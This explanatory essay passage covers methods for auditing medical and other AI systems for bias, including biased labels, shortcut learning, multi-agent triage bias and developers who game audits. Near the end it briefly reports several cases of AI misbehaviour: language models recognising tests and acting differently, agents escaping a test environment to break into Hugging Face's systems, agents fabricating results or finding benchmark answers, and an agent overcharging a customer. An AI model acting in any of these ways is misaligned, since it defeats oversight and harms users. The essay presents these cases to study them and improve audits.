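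A counterfactual test would have missed this too. The algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's race in the file would have left the score unchanged.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance. The change was smaller when the team trained new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target.

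| Target of the new model | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses. Their overall performance alone gave little reason to expect that the choice of target could nearly double the share of Black patients.

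### Who could have found the problem

This failure is strong evidence against auditing with a single, unexamined measure, but weaker evidence against automated audits in general, because Obermeyer and colleagues also found it by comparing groups in data, after choosing a second outcome. The algorithm's manufacturer then confirmed the result in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at equal scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

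The manufacturer therefore already had data that could reveal the problem. A program could have run the calibration test on every recorded outcome and flagged illness. It would also have flagged less important outcomes, and people would have had to decide which ones the score should track.

The hospital's doctors had a chance to correct the scores by reading information from health records and insurance claims, which they received for patients above the 55th percentile along with a prompt to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but their test could not distinguish the doctors' result from random picking (p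 = 0.83).

Those figures suggest that reading cases did little to fix the problem, but the doctors were choosing patients rather than auditing the algorithm. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, and the system did not send doctors the files of patients below the 55th percentile. Even a doctor who noticed a very sick patient with a low score could not have told from that one file that such errors were more common among Black patients.

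Reading the algorithm's specification would have been more useful. Researchers had known for at least two decades that US health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this and learned that the score predicted cost could have suspected the problem without opening any files.

### Biased labels

Measuring illness instead of cost helps only if the records of illness are accurate. A patient who sees doctors less often may receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed conditions can have some of the same bias as cost. In the hospital's data, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, even though the Black patients had more chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more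 severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements depend less on a doctor's judgment than diagnoses do, although someone still has to order the tests.

When an audit uses biased labels as ground truth, it can pass a biased model and flag a better one. Suppose that in each of two groups, 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 160 of the 200 in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B. One model reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly, and another correctly identifies everyone who has the disease.

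| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 160 | 100 |
| **Model that copies the diagnoses** | | |
| Error rate according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of ill patients it misses | 20% | 50% |
| **Model that finds everyone who is ill** | | |
| False positive rate according to the records | 40/840 = 4.8% | 100/900 = 11.1% |
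| Share of ill patients it misses | 0% | 0% |

By the audit's measures, the first model is perfect and the second raises false alarms more than twice as often in group B. An auditor can correct a faulty model grader's scores with a sample of human labels, but that wouldn't help here if the labels came from the same diagnoses.

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can satisfy calibration or equal error rates and still preserve an existing bias. In their example, a police force is more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have broken parole, and a model that predicts those decisions can look equally accurate for everyone. The certificate for COMPAS described earlier likewise depends on the records of who reoffended.

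Hiring tools have a similar weakness. The pymetrics models learned to pick out people who resembled an employer's current staff. If past hiring was biased, a model could reproduce that bias and still do well on its own test.

Reading a file can reveal a wrong label only if the file contains evidence of the error. A second radiologist may see a fracture that the first one missed, but no reader can find the result of a test that nobody ordered. An image may also contain too little information to settle the diagnosis. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used 20,260 skin images, with about 65% of the diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. For another 6%, experts reached a consensus diagnosis from a single image. If that consensus was wrong, asking more experts to look at the same image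 would partly repeat the method that produced the error.

### A higher score for Black patients

Auditors usually look for groups with low scores, because biased or scarce data tend to make a model perform worse. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts which surgery patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions 91 to 180 days after leaving hospital. The model did better on Black patients (AUC 0.93) than on white patients (0.86), although Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the data. A second model also had a higher AUC for Black patients (0.71) than for white patients (0.59), but that difference was not statistically significant.

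A model can have a higher AUC in one group than in another without serving that group better. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, which is easier when their risks differ widely. Suppose a model predicts every patient's true risk exactly. In one group, half the patients have a 15% risk and half have a 25% risk. In another, half have a 2% risk and half have a 38% risk. The outcome affects 20% of each group and the predictions are equally good in both, but the AUC is 0.58 in the first group and 0.78 in the second.

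The Black patients in the opioid study had a wider spread of risk. To see how much this mattered, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar white patients, based on the information the two models use, such as age, pain and other illnesses. The first model's AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and to 0.89 with two.

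After matching, the gap between Black and white patients was no longer statistically significant, but matching explained less of the gap than that suggests. The gap shrank by only about 30% to 45%, and the comparison left out most of the white patients, which makes any remaining gap harder to detect.

Ladhania and colleagues describe the result as consistent with upstream bias, meaning distortions that enter the data before anyone trains a model, such as unequal care or inconsistent measurement. They do not regard it as proof. Unmeasured differences or errors in the outcome labels could also have contributed. The outcome is a record of filled prescriptions, so a patient who no longer needed opioids looks the same as one who needed them but could not get them.

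Whatever the cause, an audit that flags only low AUCs would have listed Black patients as the group the model served best. Ladhania and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing AUCs between groups also report a matched comparison, which a program can easily produce.

Reading patients' files would not have revealed the inflated score, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients across a whole group. But the researchers knew of earlier studies that had found Black patients were less likely to receive the best treatment, including opioids, so the high score surprised them and they investigated.

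### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also reach the right answer by using a cue unrelated to the disease. For example, it may detect a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a skin cancer model that learned to associate doctors' marks on the skin with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives on images with such marks. Rulers can have the same effect, because cancer clinics often include them in photographs to track a tumour's growth.

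Suppose 80% of the cancers in a data set were photographed beside a ruler, but only 10% of the harmless moles. A model that simply flags any photo with a ruler as cancer would catch 80% of the cancers and clear 90% of the harmless moles. If the clinics used rulers equally often for men and women, an audit by sex would find no gap. A dermatologist reading the model's answers would see that most were correct, but not how the model had reached them.

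DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, on distinguishing melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They combined generated images with doctors' judgment to find out what the classifiers respond to.

1. A generative model takes a photograph and produces two altered versions, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The researchers trained the generative model to change only features that push the classifier's answer in the intended direction.
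2. The team discards pairs that contain visual flaws or fail to produce the intended answers.
3. Two dermatologists separately examine the remaining pairs in random order, without being told which image is which, and describe the differences in their own words.
4. The team counts how often the dermatologists noted each difference for each classifier.

The most common difference was the darkness of the mole or other lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and colour. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". The generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either could lead to more false alarms for people with dark skin.

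The dermatologists also noticed that some images were pinker than others. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 images from the collection described above. One classifier was more likely to label pinker images "benign", and one of the apps was more likely to label them "malignant". This test needed no human judgment, but the idea for it came from the dermatologists.

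All five classifiers also performed unsatisfactorily in an ordinary accuracy test on photographs from Stanford clinics that none of them had trained on, but this test could not show which features were responsible.

This method can also miss things, because dermatologists can report only what they notice and can describe. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* adds an automatic check, in which three other classifiers responded to the generated changes in the intended direction. This makes it less likely that the changes reflect a quirk of one model, but several models can learn the same irrelevant cue.

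### Searching the data for misleading cues

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use their tool, G-AUDIT, to look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). The tool calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute.

- **Utility** is how much knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the correct answer *Y*. The basic formula is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The tool rescales it so that 1 means the attribute gives the answer away completely.
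- **Detectability** is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text alone.

An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, because a model can detect it and use it to guess the answer. The table shows the results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images, excluding those with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
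| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-scoring attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient, so an audit by age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a model could still infer the original height. The original dimensions probably correlate with a particular camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in the image.

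Drenkow and colleagues estimated the damage possible at a seemingly small utility of 0.05. They added an artificial mark with about that utility to the images, trained a model on them, and then reversed the link between the mark and the disease in the test images. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the link was completely reversed.

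G-AUDIT shows that the data contain a shortcut, not that a particular model uses it. A model may also respond to an attribute for which G-AUDIT finds no shortcut. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the classifier that responded most strongly to darker surrounding skin had been trained only on images of light skin. Such data contain no link between dark skin and cancer for a tool like G-AUDIT to measure.

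Someone with medical knowledge also has to interpret the results, for example to recognize that a patient's age may be a legitimate clue to cancer while the year of collection is not. And the tool can test only recorded attributes. The collapsed-lung data had no labels for chest drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern and the team added them. This weakens Drenkow and colleagues' argument that the tool would detect such cues automatically and more efficiently than the manual inspection that found them.

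Someone inspecting the images could notice a cue such as a ruler, especially if they know how clinics take photographs, but they are less likely to notice subtler cues. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, reliably identified misleading features that were nearly imperceptible.

Automated detectors can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods on artificial data and found that three flagged shortcuts where none existed. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed the weakest real shortcut in the test, which only five methods detected.

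### Serious and trivial errors

An error rate counts a missed melanoma and a misspelled body part as one error each. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reports for each of two groups and makes 100 errors in each. Five of group A's errors are dangerous, compared with 30 of group B's. Both error rates are 1%, so an audit that compares them finds no difference.

A program could give dangerous errors more weight. Suppose group A has 95 trivial errors and 5 dangerous ones, while group B has 70 trivial errors and 30 dangerous ones. If a dangerous error counts as much as five trivial ones, group B's total is 1.8 times as high as group A's (220 versus 120). If it counts as much as 50, group B's total is 4.6 times as high (1,570 versus 345). Group B is worse off at any weight above 1, but people have to choose the weight and decide which errors are dangerous.

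The second task is hard to automate for written reports. Removing "no" from "no sign of a tumour" reverses the meaning but would hardly change a score based on matching words. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review, lists incorrect negation among the errors of models that write medical reports, along with invented findings and missed abnormalities. According to the review, automatic measures can help evaluate such reports but should not replace clinical review of individual cases.

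Reading is likely to reveal how severe an error is, since a clinician who sees a missed tumour understands what it could mean for the patient. This claim is supported mostly by expert advice, not by experiments comparing reviewers with programs. Reviewers can also judge only the cases they read. In the example, a reviewer would need to read about 4,500 of group A's 10,000 reports, picked at random, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous error. If an audit had already identified the errors, the reviewer could grade all 200 instead.

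Even a well-chosen measure of errors leaves out what happens to patients afterwards. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only three of which had been tested to see whether they improved patients' health. A correct warning doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores it or no treatment is available. Neither an audit nor a person reading the outputs could detect such failures without following up the patients.

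### Harms without an agreed measure

Some harms have no standard measure. Suppose one in 200 of a chatbot's stories portrays immigrants with contempt, whoever asks for the story. An audit that compares groups of users would find no difference between them, even though the stories harm the people they portray. To detect this harm, the auditor would have to group the stories by whom they are about, and someone would have to decide what counts as contempt.

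Research on stigmatising language in medical notes shows how people can make such a harm countable. Drenkow and colleagues also applied G-AUDIT to 5,201 passages from notes at Johns Hopkins. Experts had listed words that might signal bias against a patient, and annotators had judged how each was used. For example, "claims" casts doubt on the patient in "The patient claims to brush their teeth" but not in a note about insurance claims.

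With labels like these, a program can learn to recognise stigmatising language and count it for each group of patients. But the data cover only the listed words, with ten words of context on either side. The program would not count a demeaning sentence that contains none of the listed words.

Someone reading whole notes could recognise that sentence without a word list, so reading is more likely to uncover a form of demeaning language that nobody has listed. The history of these data partly supports this, since experts had to identify the suspicious words before a program could search for them. It does not show how many demeaning passages a typical reader would notice, or whether readers from different backgrounds would agree.

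A program that counts stigmatising language can also learn irrelevant cues. For two of the three kinds of stigmatising language in the study, the note's medical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. Race and sex also varied by specialty. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, and all of the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female. A program that relied on the specialty instead of the wording could therefore overcount or undercount stigmatising language about Black or female patients.

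## When the audited system differs from the one in use

Even if an audit compares the right groups, with enough data and a sound measure, its results apply only to the system it tested. Premise 5 is that this is also the system in use. That can be false when a model runs at another hospital or in a later year, when it works as part of a team of models, or when its developer prepares for the test. Auditors may also lack the access they need to check whether the two systems match.

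### A different hospital or a later year

Many hospitals use models they did not build. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports on a survey of 2,203 hospitals, in which two-thirds used predictive AI in 2025 and 74% of those had models from the company that supplies their records system. Such a company could audit a model once, on pooled data, and send every customer the same result.

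Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, examined how much results vary between hospitals. Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar overall accuracy disagree about the same patients. Bonsu trained two models to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital and combined their disagreement with the death rate in an index:

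index = 0.25 × *D* + 0.25 × *S* + 0.5 × *D* × *S*

Here *D* is the difference between the two models' AUCs divided by 0.30, and *S* is 1 − *e*^(−3 × death rate). Across 145 hospitals with at least 50 test patients each, the index ranged from 0.032 to 0.394. Bonsu concludes that each hospital should repeat the audit.

The range is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models with identical AUCs would have an index of 0.032 at a hospital where 4.6% of patients died, so some of the variation may reflect only how ill the patients were. At a hospital where 10% died, an index of 0.394 would require the AUCs to differ by 0.26. Chance could produce a difference that large at some of the smallest hospitals, because the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.12 with 50 patients and five deaths. The two models also differed in accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75.

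Other evidence suggests that a model can do much worse at a new site. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of records systems, that had an AUC of only 0.63 in an outside test, far below the advertised figure. It also reports that, of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. A single central audit could therefore miss a serious failure at one hospital, much as pooled hiring results hid gaps in individual jobs.

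Repeating the audit at every hospital makes small groups harder to test, because each hospital has fewer patients. In Bonsu's multi-hospital data, the average hospital had about 180 test patients, so a group that makes up a tenth of them would have 18, far fewer than the roughly 135 needed to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 2% one. Even when Bonsu pooled 50,650 test patients, only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for a reliable test. A sensible compromise is to audit small groups centrally and have each hospital check the results for which it has enough patients.

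An audit may also stop applying when a supplier replaces the model. Bonsu compared five models trained on the same data, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.80. In 67 of 158 subgroups, at least one pair of models differed by more than the study's minimum of 0.05.

Patient populations can change while a model stays the same. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. Roy and colleagues note that gaps between groups can also widen as patient populations and record-keeping change, and that evaluations rarely track this. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for continuously auditing systems in use.

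Whether a doctor or a program reviews cases from another hospital or from last year, the findings may not apply to the system in use. Staff who work with the model every day are better placed to notice changes. They would probably notice a 43% jump in alerts, though a program that counts alerts would detect it too. They are less likely to notice that the model has begun to miss more patients in one group, because a missed patient produces no alert.

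### One model in a team

A hospital may use several copies of a model that discuss a case before reaching a decision. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested such teams on 120 real emergency department cases, each written in five versions that differed only in the patient's race: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or not given. The teams chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and made decisions about tests, admission and other care.

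Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds of discussion, and a final step combined the five answers. Wang and colleagues tried five models and four structures:

- every copy reads all the others
- the copies form a ring, and each reads its two neighbours
- the copies form a chain, and each reads only the one before it
- one copy acts as a hub for the other four

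They ran each of the resulting 20 combinations three times. The table compares the Black and white versions of the same patients. The middle columns cover 1,440 pairs of answers per model, all given before the discussion. The last column shows how much more urgent the team's final decision was, on average, for the Black version, as a range across the four structures.

| Model | Pairs with different triage levels | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Final gap, in triage levels |
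|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent care on average, so discussion did not remove the bias. The gaps are small, equivalent to a net change of one level for one in 53 to one in 14 patients. The 20 results are not independent, because they all come from the same 120 cases.

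The average gap can be small even when many individual decisions change. Qwen3 gave different triage levels in 105 of its 1,440 pairs, 80 in one direction and 25 in the other. These differences partly cancelled out, so the average gap was only (80 − 25)/1,440 = 0.038 levels. If 80 differences had gone each way, the average gap would have been zero, even though the two versions would have received different triage levels in 160 pairs. Some of those differences would be due to chance, and an auditor would have to rerun identical versions to find out how many.

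An audit of accuracy would have missed the gap. Wang and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with the recorded triage levels for 60 of the cases. The average error for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than their recorded levels, so rating the Black version as more urgent often brought that rating slightly closer to the record.

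Wang and colleagues argue that auditing each model separately cannot certify a team of models. Their results on race do not show this very clearly, because all five models already favoured the Black version when they answered alone, so separate audits would have detected the preference. The evidence that a team's structure enlarges the gap is also weak, because Mistral's gap before any discussion, which the structure could not affect, varied from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four sets of runs.

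Their clearest example of a new bias is a sex gap in imaging. The models showed no sex gap when they answered alone, but in teams with a hub, one appeared during the first round of discussion. Answers on imaging changed in ten cases, each time in favour of men, and the gap had disappeared by the final decision. An audit of final decisions would correctly find no gap in the care patients receive. The gap during discussion would matter more if doctors also read the discussion.

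Manual inspection does worse than an automated audit here. In a further test, Wang and colleagues had the copies explain their answers. The team's final triage level differed between versions of the same patient in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race. Someone reading one patient's record would see a plausible decision with nothing to compare it to, and watching live use would not help because each real patient appears in only one version. A counterfactual test on the whole team reveals the difference because it runs both versions.

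Telling the final step to be fair, or removing all mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels. By then, race had already influenced the triage levels and test orders that the copies passed on. Withholding race from every copy at the start removes the gap between versions by design, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. In real records, though, other details may still indicate a patient's race.

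### Developers who know the test

A developer who knows which cases an auditor will use can improve results on those cases and leave everything else unchanged. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road.

Manual inspection can fail in the same way. According to internal Meta documents reported by Reuters (2025), Japanese regulators judged the company's efforts against scams by searching its public ad library. Meta's staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for four days in a row, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. A Meta spokesperson denied that this was misleading, saying the company had also removed the ads from its platforms. But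 clean results for those searches gave little information about scams that other searches would have found.

Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit of selection rates. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 test cases, half from each group, where the gap between the groups' selection rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing two answers brings the gap within the limit.

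The auditor can include cases for which it already knows the model's real answers, perhaps because it submitted them earlier through the public service. If the developer cannot recognise these cases, the chance of catching a change is

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *m* is the number of changed answers, *n* the number of test cases and *k* the number of cases with known answers. With two changes among 400 answers and 50 known cases, the chance is only 22%.

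Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test within a much larger set. The developer commits to answers for the whole set, and encryption lets the auditor retrieve some of them without revealing which. A developer who wants to be confident of passing then has to change many more answers. In their calculations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small in a set of online posts where the smallest group made up 8%. The calculations may also overstate the benefit because they assume the developer changes enough answers to pass, when a developer might risk changing fewer.

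A company can also replace the model after an honest audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how unfair the replacement could be if it has to match the original only on the audited cases. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the original model selects half of each. Even if the auditor chooses the best 200 cases to check, the replacement could have a gap of 80 percentage points between men and women. This worst case assumes the company can build any model it likes, and the gaps were smaller in experiments with ordinary models. Larger audits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

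Auditors can still give a guarantee if the developer falsifies only some of the answers. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a developer who follows the auditor's running estimate and alters answers to make the gap between groups look smaller. Their auditor submits one person from each group and asks which one the model favours. It then repeats the question with similar people and accepts the majority answer.

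An answer can mislead the auditor because the developer altered it or because the model really treats the similar people differently. If the combined chance of this, β, is below one half, then for *N* comparisons and an overall failure chance of δ, the auditor needs

(2/(1 − 2β)²) × ln(2*N*/δ)

questions per comparison. With 100 comparisons and δ = 0.05, that is 26 questions each if β is 10% and 415 if β is 40%. The guarantee also requires a large enough supply of similar people.

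In a test on the COMPAS data, the simulated developer could alter each answer with 40% probability. The average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of a method that tries to reconstruct the model rose from 0 to 0.074. This was a mild test, because only about six corrupted queries per run remained after filtering. The guarantee also doesn't cover a developer who can falsify most of the answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility that the auditor also colludes with the company. A cryptographic proof can show that an auditor calculated a result correctly, but not that the auditor used the model's real answers.

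A reviewer who reads only the answers a company supplies is as exposed to these problems as an automated audit. Both can do better by drawing cases from live use without warning. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research showing that language models can often recognise when they are being tested, so a model may behave differently under audit even if its developer does not intend it to.

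### The access an auditor needs

Companies often refuse outsiders access to a model's internal workings, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues measured how much difference this access makes. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the model they could see, and how many queries or examples they had.

One task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a classifier's average predictions, tested on 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs gains little from also seeing the calculations.

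By contrast, auditing networks that saw only the reported yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50) at detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one case as its answer to another, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the AUC to about 0.69 on average. An ordinary subgroup audit therefore mainly needs data if the reported answers are genuine, but checking that they are genuine may require access to the model or an independent source of its answers.

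Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the networks could detect when four large language models were lying. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. But the AUC averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training examples, even with full access and all the data.

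These figures can't be used to judge how much access a particular audit needs, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and the simulated developer did not try to fake the internal calculations. Goyal and colleagues expect faking these calculations to be harder than changing an answer, but a determined developer might manage it.

Someone who reads only a model's outputs has the lowest level of access in these experiments, and could not make sense of the internal layers without software. People can also get access in other ways, such as by talking to staff or comparing a company's logs with what users saw on their screens, but a company can restrict those too. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers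 spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

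## How people and automated audits share the work

Most of the methods described so far combine people and software. In some, a program picks out errors and a person interprets them. In others, a model grades outputs and people check a sample. The practical question is which steps people should keep doing.

### Software that writes tests for people to judge

In one arrangement, software invents the test cases. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which does this for programs that process text. For example, a tester might suspect that a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative mislabels neutral statements about identity as negative.

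1. The tester enters a few example sentences on the topic.
2. A language model, originally GPT-3, reads several of them and writes dozens of similar ones.
3. AdaTest runs these through the program under test and ranks them by how badly the program fails.
4. The tester reads the top few, discards invalid tests and sorts the rest into subtopics. The language model then uses them as examples for the next round.

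Repeating these steps moves the search towards failures. One tester started with "This is not good", which the program correctly rated as having no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the program rated "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as 94% likely to be positive.

The tester's judgment matters because many of the generated tests are invalid. For example, the language model produced "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that the program should not label negative, although the sentence clearly expresses a complaint.

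Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to look for failures in two models, giving them eight minutes for each task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing tests from templates. They found many failures even on two topics where published CheckList tests had shown error rates of only 4% and 0% for the same model, so a model can pass a fixed set of tests and still fail on slightly different wording.

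In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political comments that a moderation tool wrongly labelled toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as without it. They all worked without it first, so practice explains part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

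Half of these testers were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote comments for both sides. Six other people judged whether they could imagine posting the comments written for their own side. They approved comments about twice as often when the tester shared that view as when the tester was pretending to. Audits therefore still need testers who belong to the affected groups, even when tests can be written faster.

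AdaTest also helps people check fixes. After Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a model to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began labelling "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of testing exposed the new error, which a rerun of the original tests could have missed.

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave testers more control. Their version, AdaTest++, lets testers ask for particular kinds of test in plain language and shows which topics they have covered. The researchers watched how six experts on algorithmic harm worked and turned their strategies into reusable requests.

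Six employees of a technology company then each spent 30 minutes auditing either a commercial sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average, across 26 topics in all. The language model had helped write 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot.

The testers often supplied the first idea. One saw a children's mathematics textbook nearby and asked the bot arithmetic questions. Later, surprising suggestions from the software gave testers new directions to explore. In one case, the classifier labelled "He was born into a poor family" negative and the same sentence about a wealthy family positive. In another, the bot answered a question by saying there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

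Testers could also mark a result "Not sure", and those auditing the bot did so about six times each. In some of these cases, nobody had defined a correct answer. For instance, it was unclear whether a sentiment classifier should label "She is an illegal immigrant" negative because of the wording or neutral because it states a fact. Automated scoring would have to count the answer as right or wrong.

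Both studies show that the software helps people find failures, but neither tested it without a person, so they don't show how much the people add. The counts are also weak evidence of how common the failures are, because the testers were searching for them.

### Audits led by users

Ordinary users sometimes start audits themselves. Rastogi and colleagues cite research on informal audits in which many users test a widely used system together, but they warn that these audits depend on people's creativity and often on unpaid work.

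In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they posted pairs of photographs to test it. Twitter had checked the software for bias before launch and found none. The company then ran a larger audit and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and a 7% departure in favour of white women over Black women (Rumman Chowdhury, *Sharing Learnings About Our Image Cropping Algorithm*, 2021).

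The users had noticed a real problem that the company's earlier test had missed. But their examples could not show how large it was, because people are more likely to share striking failures than uneventful results. Once the users had shown where to look, the audit measured the problem's size.

### Reading what agents did

To complete a task, an AI agent can take hundreds of steps, such as searching a database, running code and talking to a customer. Most tests score only the final result. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, with 21,730 runs in total. The logs contained 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 115,000 per run, which is far too much for people to read in full.

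They used a language model to search 2,184 of the logs for specified kinds of behaviour, including broken instructions, failed tools and shortcuts. People wrote the questions, read examples and refined the criteria. The search found problems that the scores had hidden:

- In eight runs on a set of web research tasks, agents found the test's answers online, though in some cases they did not use them.
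- Agents asked to reproduce scientific results sometimes inserted plausible numbers instead of running the code.
- A customer-service agent charged a simulated customer $2,010 on the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000.

If a score records only success or failure, an agent that declines to answer gets the same score as one that leaks a customer's card details. Once software has labelled what happened in each run, an auditor can use the labels to compare groups of runs, as with any other slice of the data. In the attempts to reproduce scientific results, for example, agents met obstacles such as missing software in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones.

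The log search also exposed an error in the test. The instructions for the official customer-service agent included examples from the test, so the agent had seen some of the material it was scored on. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the scores.

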